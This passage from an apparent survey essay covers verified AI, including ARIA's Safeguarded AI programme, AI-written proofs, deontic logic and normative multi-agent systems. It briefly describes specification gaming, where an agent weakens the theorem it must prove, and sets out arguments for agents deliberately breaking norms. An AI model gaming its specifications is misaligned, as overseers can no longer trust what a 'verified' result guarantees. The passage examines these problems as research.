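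$$P_M(\text{the system violates } \varphi) \le \varepsilon$$

where M is the world model, φ the specification and ε a small number that reflects how much risk society accepts. Winfield's simulator, his danger ratings and Dennis's model checker are small versions of these three parts. The 2024 proposal is far more ambitious, because the world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and must err on the side of caution where it cannot be exact.

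Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an example of what theory can achieve. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. But engineers could work from the physics of loads and materials. An AI system that talks to millions of people would need a comparable theory of how people react, and nobody has one. The specification is also difficult, because a rule against actions that harm people requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to define, though theoretical proposals exist.

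David Dalrymple tried to put the idea into practice as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple's reason, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

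Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the earlier plan assumed that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, an assumption that progress at the frontier had proved wrong. The programme began by seeking guarantees about what AI does, but now mostly uses AI to obtain guarantees about other software. It builds open-source proof tools and funds eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to the code on Android devices. It is due to end in late 2027.

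### Cheap proofs and the choice of what to prove

That change of direction makes sense because AI has greatly reduced the human work that proofs require. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code according to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), and roughly 20 person-years according to *Pre-QED* (2026). General coding agents can now do much of this work, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports better results from them than from specialised proof systems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls the language model "a tireless, fallible generator of candidates". Nobody has to trust the agents, because a separate program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is wrong.

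Some of the work of proving code correct remains. *Vero* (2026) reported in August that, in tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met about 87 per cent of individual specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but this did not mean that it could finish whole code repositories. Those required long chains of supporting theorems, which made up more than 70 per cent of the proof lines in a typical completed repository. A LessWrong post, *please measure verification burden*, adds that people who base safety plans on proof need to know whether developers will have to do this work once or continually.

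For ethical robots, deciding whose safety comes first was always a bigger obstacle than the effort of proof. Dennis and colleagues built their whole prototype in less than a week, and the model checker searched it automatically. Easier proofs would allow a larger grid, more people and more realistic movement, but someone would still have to make that decision.

A proof checker can't check whether a theorem is the right one to prove. Ammann describes how a team working on the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also meet it. *Pre-QED* concludes that the bottleneck has moved from proving theorems to choosing which ones to prove, and warns that people may trust a "verified" library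 whose theorem covers only one sequence of calls.

AI can also help write specifications. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected agents to translate between ordinary and formal language, and called the loss of subtleties in translation "a manageable risk". However, *Specula* (2026) reported that AI-written models of software often left out important behaviour and allowed states that the real system never reaches. An agent that writes both the theorem and the proof could also weaken the theorem to make it easier to prove, which would be a case of specification gaming.

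*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. Many Claude Code agents work in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system, and may edit the specifications of individual functions. If those specifications conflict, the proof of the theorem about the whole system fails, so people can concentrate on checking that theorem and its assumptions. There is no such theorem against which to check an ethical robot's ranking of principles. People have to decide whether damaging a greenhouse is worse than entering a military zone, and a robot could be verified just as easily against either answer. Ammann accepts that specifications contain such choices, and Safeguarded AI includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about them.

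## Agents that reason about norms and can break them

The model checker that examined Ethan's choices ran the program's own code, but in a multi-agent system with several owners, nobody has all the code. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, describe an early case, Stanford's Gofer project, which planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in one building, with members of the department each programming their own. No single programmer could have planned all the movements, because robots would come and go and every change would mean reprogramming the rest. If the robots instead negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested that the owners agree on some rules beforehand, such as keeping to the right.

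Researchers call a system open if agents built by outsiders can join and leave it. The operator of such a system, such as an electronic marketplace, has to govern the agents' behaviour from outside. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the agents are rational but that "no internal architecture is known". Governing from outside is attractive because it works the same way whether an agent is controlled by hand-written rules, a trained network or a person typing. The drawback is that the operator cannot tell a badly designed agent from any other until it does something wrong.

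### Obligations that apply after a violation

A program that monitors norms has to work out what they require, including what they require of someone who has just broken one. Deontic logic was the obvious tool. Its modern form, introduced by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, adds an operator O to ordinary logic. Op means that p is obligatory, O¬p that p is forbidden, and ¬O¬p that p is permitted. In the standard version, Op is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning one where all obligations are met. It follows that if O(p → q) and Op are true, so is Oq, and that Op and O¬p are never both true.

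In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found four ordinary sentences that this logic cannot handle. Here g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | Og |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O(g → t) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → O¬t |
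| He does not go | ¬g |

In English the sentences are consistent. But the formulas for the first two imply Ot and those for the other two imply O¬t, so Jones both ought and ought not to tell his neighbours. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could conclude that Jones has any obligation at all.

Rewriting the formulas doesn't help much. If the second sentence becomes g → Ot, it follows from ¬g alone, because logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og, because Jones goes in every ideal world, so the "if" part is false there. Either change removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences redundant, though none is redundant in English.

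The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because somebody has violated another obligation. Multi-agent systems have many such norms. For example, a seller who misses the two-day deadline must refund the buyer, and a passenger without a ticket must pay a fine. A logic that fails when Jones stays at home is no use for enforcing these rules.

A common repair uses conditional obligations. O(q | p) means that q holds in the best of the situations in which p holds. Suppose the best situation is that Jones goes and tells his neighbours, the worst is that he tells them but stays at home, and the other two rank equally in between. He goes in the best situation overall, so he should go. By the same reasoning, he should tell them if he goes and should not tell them if he stays, and all three obligations hold without contradiction.

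However, to determine what Jones should do now, the logic needs a rule that derives actual obligations from conditional ones. Such a rule could infer O¬t from the fact that he isn't going, or Ot from the fact that he ought to go. Both inferences look reasonable, but allowing both brings back the contradiction.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law, so their model has no violations. They define a constraint as a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in every state where φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action, and it applies equally to all agents. A law also changes what an agent can predict. A car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or hit another car, but if the right traffic rules are in force, it will complete the turn.

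The designers choose a set F of "focal states", the situations that agents may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in F, an agent in $s_1$ has a plan that obeys the law and is certain to reach $s_2$, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. The law must therefore forbid enough to stop agents from wrecking each other's plans, but still leave them plans to follow. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent every collision between robots but also stop them from reaching their destinations.

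Their main example is an n-by-n grid, such as the aisles of a warehouse. Each robot can move to a neighbouring point or stay where it is, and two robots collide if they are at the same point. Suppose first that the robots have no sensors. One law then makes them all follow a winding loop through every point, right along the odd rows and left along the even ones, without stopping. They all move at the same speed, so they never collide, and each robot reaches any destination within about n² steps. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot must travel 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it.

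A better law assumes that robots can detect others one point away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original. Robots move right along odd rows, left along even rows, down odd columns and up even columns. At junctions, the robot that arrives first goes first. Inside the blocks between the streets, the rules are more complicated and include compulsory waiting. If the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n, a journey that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes at most about three times as long. Each robot's owner can choose its destinations and plan its route without knowing anything about the other robots.

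Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents, and proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of states. They didn't find this too discouraging, because a law has to be computed only once, before the system starts. The problem also becomes tractable if an agent's state splits into separate parts, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each part. For example, traffic laws may affect a robot's location, but a law about closing windows doesn't.

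The assumption that agents obey the law is harder to defend. The robots following the winding-loop law can't see, so if one stops, the next may run into it. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked how vulnerable the society would be to "rogue agents", and listed this among the harder assumptions to relax. Tennenholtz (1998) added that if different people design the agents, obeying some laws might be irrational for them. One owner may do better by cheating even when a law is useful in the technical sense that everyone can reach every goal.

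### Electronic institutions

One way to stop agents from breaking norms is to make violations impossible. From the late 1990s, researchers in Barcelona, including Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra, developed electronic institutions, modelled on the auction house of a Catalan fish market. Outside agents take part only by sending messages. The institution is divided into scenes, such as registration, the auction and the settling of accounts, and each scene has a protocol that specifies who may send which messages, and when. A program called a governor sits between each agent and the institution and passes on only the messages that the protocol allows at that point.

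In the fish auction, the auctioneer calls out falling prices and the first buyer to bid gets the lot. If an agent bids before the round has opened, or has registered only as a seller, its governor doesn't pass the bid on to the auctioneer, whether the agent is greedy, faulty or malicious.

But the protocol covers only messages that pass through the governors. Two buyers who agree by email to keep prices low can carry out their agreement entirely in permitted messages. Blocking messages also works better for prohibitions than for obligations. The institution can stop a buyer from bidding out of turn, but it can't make the buyer pay unless it has taken a deposit first.

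### Agents that decide whether to comply

In a social law or an electronic institution, only the designer reasons about norms. Several researchers wanted the agents to do some of this reasoning. *Autonomous agents with norms* (Dignum, 1999) used deontic logic to model norms at three levels: the conventions of a society, contracts between agents, and an agent's private norms. Its belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose plans based on explicit beliefs about the world, desires and existing commitments.

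In 1999, Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur presented a design for "deliberative normative agents". Such an agent stores norms explicitly, can learn of them from others, and can adopt or reject them. An adopted norm acts as a goal about the agent's own reasoning, and can influence which goals the agent generates and pursues, and which plans it considers and carries out. For example, a norm of delivering within two days might give a seller's agent the goal of shipping today and make it reject a slow courier. The agent can also violate a norm it has adopted in a particular case. Castelfranchi and colleagues claimed that such "intelligent" violation could be useful to a society. They specified where in its reasoning the agent should decide whether to violate a norm, but not how it should decide.

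López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004), in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, supplied part of the missing procedure. They represent a norm as a record of who must comply, who benefits, what goals the norm sets, when it applies, what the exceptions are, and what rewards and punishments follow. An agent that is thinking of joining a society collects all the norms that would apply to it and works out two sets of its own goals: those that membership would help and those that its new responsibilities would hinder. It joins if

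$$\mathrm{imp}(\text{goals helped}) \ge \mathrm{imp}(\text{goals hindered})$$

where imp measures how important a set of goals is, given the agent's current motivations. López y López and colleagues assume that a function for this exists and leave its workings open. On joining, the agent adopts the society's norms, but it may still drop one later if its motivations change. It may also have reasons to stay after membership has stopped paying, such as an unfinished commitment, a favour to return or a threat from another member. An agent that has borrowed money from a credit bureau, for instance, can't leave until it has repaid the loan.

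Turning such models into working software has taken a long time. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that has to get to work and can walk, share a ride, drive or take the train. Train passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine. For this norm the programmer writes three plans: buy a ticket, knowingly travel without one, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. The programmer labels each plan with its consequences, such as the ticket price, the fine or the loss of reputation, and the agent chooses according to which consequences it prefers. It can also decide to drive.

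Winikoff and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier approaches. Five let an agent violate a norm intentionally, but none let it add a step to its plan, such as buying a ticket, so that it could comply with a norm.

### BOID and the order of priorities

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) attempted to specify exactly how an agent should settle conflicts. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a separate component made up of rules of the form "if a, then w". The paper lists 15 kinds of conflict, within one component or between several. For example, someone may want to smoke in an office where smoking is forbidden, or want a nap but intend to catch a plane.

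The agent starts with a set of observed facts and adds conclusions one at a time. A rule applies if its "if" part is already in the set and the opposite of its conclusion is not. When several rules apply, the agent uses the one with the highest priority. After each addition, it rechecks its beliefs to see what else follows. A conclusion added early therefore blocks any later one that contradicts it.

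An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. Such an agent would conclude that it is going on holiday even though it believes it can't get time off. They call an agent social if obligations come before desires and selfish if desires come first. If earlier intentions outrank both, the agent is "simple-minded", or stable. A stable agent that already plans to go to the cinema will go, even if it now has an obligation to visit its mother, unless something makes it reconsider.

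One of their examples concerns a trip to a conference. Here it is in a slightly tidied form:

- Belief: the secretary has booked an expensive flight.
- Belief: with an expensive flight, staying within budget means a cheap hotel.
- Belief: with an expensive flight, a good hotel means going over budget.
- Intention: go to the conference.
- Obligation: if going to the conference, stay within budget.
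- Desire: stay in a good hotel.

The two agents below both put beliefs first and intentions second, and differ only in what comes next.

| Step | Social: obligations, then desires | Selfish: desires, then obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Third component | Stay within budget | Stay in a good hotel |
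| Beliefs again | So the hotel is cheap | So the trip goes over budget |
| Fourth component | The desire for a good hotel is blocked | The obligation to stay within budget is blocked |

The selfish agent violates its obligation, and anyone who reads the rules can see why. But the ranking doesn't depend on how important each obligation or desire is, so a social agent puts even the most trivial obligation ahead of its most important desire, and a selfish agent would go over budget by any amount for a slightly better room.

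A ranking isn't enough to resolve some conflicts. Broersen and colleagues use an example from earlier work by Dignum and others, in which Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris but can't do both. If he decides not to help Bob, he ought to tell him. This is another contrary-to-duty obligation, and it doesn't apply until Al has decided. It should still affect his decision, because if he lets Bob down without telling him, Bob will think him unreliable. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions, including consequences, before it picks one.

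Broersen and colleagues list several ways to pick a set, including choosing at random and choosing the one that satisfies more desires, but they admit that all of them have drawbacks and leave the matter to further research. BOID therefore gives an exact procedure for conflicts that a ranking can settle. For the rest, it specifies only where in the program the method for choosing should go. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) present a successor to this design, intended to make explicit how an agent adopts goals and sets priorities among them.

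### Regimentation and sanctions

An electronic institution enforces its protocol by regimentation, which makes violation impossible. The alternative is to leave the forbidden action available and punish agents that take it. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, distinguish two purposes of such sanctions. Some are compensation, like library fines, which make a late return largely acceptable as long as the borrower pays. Others are deterrents, which are meant to make violation so unattractive that nobody chooses it.

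Regimentation works almost regardless of an agent's motives, but only if the agent has no way round the barrier and the designer has foreseen every situation in which someone might need to pass. Bench-Capon and Modgil use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a park closed to vehicles. Bollards at the entrance enforce the rule, but they also keep out an ambulance when someone in the park has a heart attack, even though the rule was meant to keep park users safe. If the park had relied on a written rule and a fine instead, the ambulance driver could have broken the rule and driven in.

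Sanctions require much more of the agent, which has to know the norm, foresee the punishment and dislike it enough to change its plans. The 2007 paper *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems* starts from an agent that complies because it dislikes sanctions, then lists exceptions, beginning with an agent that prefers the violation and its punishment to compliance. Compliance also depends on the chance of being caught. If a train ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, an agent that cares only about money will buy a ticket only if inspectors catch more than one fare dodger in 20. Winikoff and colleagues think people don't reason so narrowly, and allow their agents to give weight to reputation and the public good. But an operator who can't inspect an agent doesn't know whether its programmer included either of these considerations.

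It is also unclear what it means to punish software. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that software agents feel neither pleasure nor pain and are easy to replace, so they treat each agent as a proxy for the person it represents. A fine then works because the agent's human owner pays it and has a reason to fix the agent or switch it off. If the owner is untraceable, or can register the same program again under another name, the fine loses most of its effect.

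### The case for agents that can disobey

An obvious safety objection to such agents is that a machine that can decide to break a rule can decide wrongly, so it seems much safer to build one that can't break rules. Broersen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which holds that programs should never violate rules, just as they should never fail. They reply, following Dignum, that agents are autonomous and so can violate obligations. That is true of other people's agents, but it isn't a reason to build one that breaks rules.

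López y López and colleagues have a better argument. They accept that norms exist to prevent conflicts, which could return if agents were free to ignore them. But they argue that a designer has to deal with violation anyway, because an agent's goals can conflict with a society's norms, the norms can conflict with each other, and an agent may belong to several societies with different norms. The last two reasons are the strongest because they apply even to an agent that tries to obey. If one norm requires a delivery agent to hand over a customer's records and another forbids it, the agent will violate one of them whatever it does. Ethan was in the same position when landing at any site would break some principle, and its designers had to rank the violations in advance.

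Unforeseen situations provide another argument for letting agents break norms. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a robot guide dog whose user tells it to cross because the light is green. The robot detects a car running the red light and disobeys, moving the other way. A designer could add an exception for oncoming cars, but Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an exhaustive list of exceptions is possible only in small, controlled environments. Bench-Capon and Modgil similarly accept that prohibitions may work well in a closed system simple enough to model completely, but argue that agents in an open system must be able to judge when a violation is justified. They propose that agents do this by reasoning about values.

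These arguments show that an agent needs some way to handle cases in which its norms fail, but not that it will judge those cases well. The threat of punishment is a poor safeguard against bad judgement because it also discourages justified violations. For example, an ambulance driver who expects a fine may hesitate to break a traffic rule. The authorities can waive the penalty afterwards, but only if they agree that the violation was justified.

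Slavkovik and colleagues try to solve this by sorting violations according to the agent's reasons. A driverless taxi is fined for speeding to save time, but not for speeding because its passenger needs a hospital. A platform punishes activists who post banned images to change its rules, but also records their protest as a sign that the rule may need reform. A car that speeds to show off its owner's wealth is classed as a troll and punished without any such record. Slavkovik and colleagues add that people also need room to disobey. Digital systems make it tempting to make every norm impossible to break, which may infringe people's rights and prevents the disobedience that would have shown that a norm was bad.

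The proposal is a conceptual design that Slavkovik and colleagues chose not to test on a toy system. It needs agents to give reasons for what they did, but it assumes that nobody knows how they work inside, so some of those reasons are hard to verify. The speeding taxi's claim about its passenger is easy to check against hospital records, but it is much harder to check whether an agent broke a rule in protest. A troll that knows the categories has every incentive to claim that it did.

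## Choosing norms by how well they serve a value

An operator who can't inspect the agents on a platform can still choose the norms that apply to them. Researchers centred on the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona have developed ways to compute that choice from a society's values. They call this value alignment, meaning that the norms are aligned with a value, whatever goals the agents have.

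### A value as a preference between states

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) treats a value as a preference between states of the world. Someone who values equality between men and women, for example, prefers a state in which they get equal pay. The function $\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s')$ gives a number from −1 to 1 for how much agent α prefers state s′ to state s with respect to value v. A positive number means s′ is better, and 0 means the two are equally good.

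Norms matter because they change what actions lead to. Without taxes, someone who receives a salary of €1,000 ends up €1,000 richer. With a 20 per cent income tax, the same action leads to a state in which they are €800 richer. A path is a sequence of such steps from state to state. The alignment of norm n with value v is the average preference per step over all the paths that are possible under n:

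$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v}=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\mathrm{length}(p)}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}\left(p_I[d],\,p_F[d]\right)}{\sum_{p}\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

Here p is a path, length(p) is its number of steps, and $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the states before and after its d-th step. A positive result means that, under the norm, the world tends to move towards states that α prefers. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so in practice a program randomly samples paths of a fixed length. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) repeats the definition in nearly the same words.

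Sierra and colleagues illustrate it with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, agents α and β either cooperate or defect. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. There are three possible norms: no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a fixed tax of one third. If x and y are the two agents' total gains so far, one way to measure equality is

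$$\mathrm{Prf}(s,s')=\frac{|x-y|}{\max\{x,y\}}-\frac{|x'-y'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}$$

so α prefers a step that shrinks the gap between them, as a share of the larger total.

The paper gives only the resulting rankings of the norms, but a two-round game is short enough to work out by hand. We assume that α always cooperates and that β may cooperate or defect in each round. Both agents start with nothing, which we can count as perfect equality. The table shows the total preference along each of the four paths.

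| β's two moves | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| Defect, cooperate | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| Defect, defect | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Alignment (total ÷ 8 steps) | −0.275 | −0.268 | −0.275 |

If β cooperates and then defects, without a tax the agents finish with 6 and 15, a relative gap of 9/15. The incremental tax leaves them with 3 and 7, a relative gap of 4/7. All three norms have negative alignment because none stops β from exploiting α, but the incremental tax does slightly better than the others. The one-third tax does no better than no tax, since taking the same share from both agents leaves the relative gap unchanged.

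Sierra and colleagues simulated 20,000 ten-round games for each set-up. By this measure, the incremental tax ranked first whenever one of the agents always made the same move, and all three norms tied when both moved at random. They also tried three other meanings of "equality". An agent that wanted equality only if it didn't lose by it was usually indifferent between the norms. The paper also counts wanting higher gains for oneself, regardless of equality, as a way of defining the value. An agent with that preference ranked no tax first and the incremental tax last when it always cooperated and β moved at random. The quality of the formula's results therefore depends on the preference function someone chooses, and Sierra and colleagues leave the general form of that function to future work.

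Although the measure in the example averages over the path, only the first and last states affect how paths of equal length score. The measure subtracts each state's gap from the previous state's, so the gaps in between cancel out. A norm that kept α destitute for nine rounds and made the agents equal in the tenth would score as well as one that kept them equal throughout. Sierra and colleagues mention that some people might prefer steady improvement to fluctuation, but their formula doesn't account for this. The formula also treats all steps as equally likely, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because agents choose what to do.

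### Searching for the best tax code

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use a computer to find the norms. The designer writes norms with adjustable numbers in them, such as tax rates, and a function $f_v$ that rates any state from −1 to 1 according to how well it serves value v. The program simulates the society under many different settings and looks for the one with the highest alignment, which is now the expected rating of the final state alone:

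$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}=\mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\text{final state under } N)\right]$$

N is a complete set of norms with all its numbers filled in.

Their example is a society of 200 agents who start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and is then paid out. Ten agents are evaders, who always try not to pay. The first of four norms sets a tax rate for each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest, and the second sets the share of the fund that each fifth receives. The other two set the chance of catching an evader, which can't exceed one half, and the fine.

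For equality, Montes and Sierra use $f = 1 - 2G$, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. They take fairness to mean that evaders should be punished, and use $f = 2q - 1$, where q is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. To account for both values, they multiply the two ratings and make the product negative if both are negative.

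A genetic algorithm searches for the best tax codes. It scores each of 100 candidates on 500 simulated runs of ten steps, blends the numbers of those that do well to make new candidates, and repeats. The table shows the best codes it found. For the last row, the algorithm maximised the lower of the two alignments.

| Optimised for | Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth (%) | Shares of fund (%) | Chance of catching | Fine | Equality | Fairness |
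|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of both | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower of the two | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The equality code lowers the Gini index from about 0.33 to 0.025, but most of the evaders become the richest people in the society. The fairness code puts about 96 per cent of evaders in the poorest fifth. It does this by taking almost nothing from that fifth and giving it almost nothing, so that evaders who fall into it can't climb out. But the poorest fifth has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the people held there have done nothing wrong. The rating function counts only where evaders end up, so the search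 could reach a high score despite this harm. This is specification gaming, though the search optimised a tax code rather than a trained agent. Montes and Sierra notice the harm to law-abiding agents. They expect designers to study the results, change the norms or the rating functions if something looks unacceptable, and search again.

### Which norm does the work, and for which value

To help designers study a result, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the credit for a team's success among its members. Imagine introducing the four norms one at a time and recording how much the alignment rises with each. The rise depends on which norms are already in force, so the Shapley value averages it over all 24 possible orders:

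$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{N'\subseteq N\setminus\{n_i\}}\frac{|N'|!\,(|N|-|N'|-1)!}{|N|!}\left(\mathrm{Algn}_{N'\cup\{n_i\},v}-\mathrm{Algn}_{N',v}\right)$$

N′ is any set of norms that doesn't include $n_i$, |N′| is the number of norms in it, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those norms come before $n_i$. Norms that haven't been introduced yet take their baseline settings, which are no tax, an equal share of the fund for each fifth, no chance of catching evaders and no fine. Montes and Sierra prove that the Shapley values add up to the total improvement over this baseline.

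| Optimised for | Tax rates | Shares of fund | Catching | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Product of both | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

(The last row adds up to 0.83 and should come to 0.88, so at least one of its figures must be slightly off.)

For fairness, the way the fund is shared out matters about as much as catching and fining evaders. For equality, nearly all the credit goes to the tax rates, but equal payouts are already part of the baseline, so the tax rates are credited with what taxing and sharing achieve together. Montes and Sierra see the equality result as support for their conjecture that inequality shrinks as soon as the taxes are collected. Collection can't be the main explanation, because the equality code taxes every fifth at broadly similar rates, and a tax at a single rate leaves relative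 wealth unchanged. If two people have 20 and 80, a 25 per cent tax leaves them with 15 and 60, so the richer one still has four times as much. That ratio falls only when the 25 collected is split equally, which brings them to 27.5 and 72.5. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from the 0.03 that it doesn't matter how the fund is distributed.

The zero in the last row also needs careful reading, because the tax rates may raise alignment in some combinations and lower it in others, with an average of zero. Montes and Sierra checked whether adding a norm ever lowers alignment, and for that code it sometimes does.

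Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value to examine several norms for one value. To examine several values under one set of norms, they call the values compatible to degree d if the alignment with each is at least d. Equality and fairness are compatible only to degree −0.28 under the equality code, and to degree 0.60 under the fairness code. A search for the code with the highest degree produced the one in the last row of the first table, which reached 0.74. This code splits the society into two groups, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less, and puts the evaders in the poorer group. Many people would hesitate to call that distribution equal, whatever its Gini index.

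These results don't support conclusions about real taxes, which Montes and Sierra say the model isn't meant to reflect reliably. Their law-abiding agents pay whatever the rate is, and their evaders try to cheat whatever the fine is. A real taxpayer facing a rate of 79 per cent might work less, move away or start evading. The method does allow for agents that make such decisions, but Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change with the kinds of agent in the society and their proportions. So an operator of an open system, who doesn't know how the agents decide, can't be sure that the norms that work best in the simulation will also work best in practice. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) address this problem by looking for norms that rational agents would choose to follow. They simulate traffic in which successful norms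 spread through the population and unsuccessful ones die out. However, their aim is coordination, and it can be in everyone's interest to obey a norm that doesn't serve any particular moral value.

### Rating norms without simulating them

Marc Serramia and colleagues, who also belong to this research programme, don't simulate outcomes. They rate how much each candidate norm promotes or demotes each of a society's ranked values. An early version of the idea, in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), prefers a set of norms the more it supports the values a society prefers. (Value-based argumentation uses such orderings too, and calls them audiences.)

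A later version derives the ratings of norms from ratings of actions. For each value v, an action has two scores between −1 and 1, $\alpha^+$ for how praiseworthy it is to do it and $\alpha^-$ for how praiseworthy it is not to. An obligation to perform the action promotes v by $(\alpha^+-\alpha^-)/2$, and a prohibition by the same amount with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's score, and the designer chooses the fraction. The least important value has a weight of 1, and each value above it has a weight 1 more than the combined weight of all those below it.

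In one of their examples, agents come across litter on their way somewhere. Civility ranks above timeliness, so civility has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. Permissions here count as much as obligations.

| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clear litter that blocks their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clear all the litter they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
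| Agents may kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The best set of norms is the one with the highest total among sets in which no two norms conflict or overlap. Finding it is a standard optimisation problem, which is to maximise the sum of $x_i$ times norm i's total, where $x_i$ is 1 if norm i is in the set and 0 if it isn't, subject to $x_i + x_j \le 1$ for every pair that conflicts or overlaps. Any two of the litter norms conflict or overlap, so the best set contains only the first norm, which has the highest total.

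This takes much less work than simulating a society, but the result depends on untested numbers. The ranking only places civility above timeliness, and the weight of 2 is a convention. With a weight of 6, the winner would be the obligation to clear all litter in sight (2.0 against 1.9). Montes and Sierra criticise the approach for taking the link between norms and values as given, and argue that norms have to be judged by their effects. But their own functions for equality and fairness also came from the designers, and the fairness function was poor. Simulation can't test whether the designer specified the right state, only whether a norm produces it.

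Serramia and colleagues also tried taking the numbers from a large opinion survey, the 2017 European Values Study. They used it to decide whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The two values were religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion was the share of respondents who considered religion important, and the rating of an action under religion was those respondents' average answer to a related question. The other respondents supplied the figures for permissiveness in the same way. For adoption in Sweden this gives 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56, so the method recommends permitting it. It recommends permitting both practices in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

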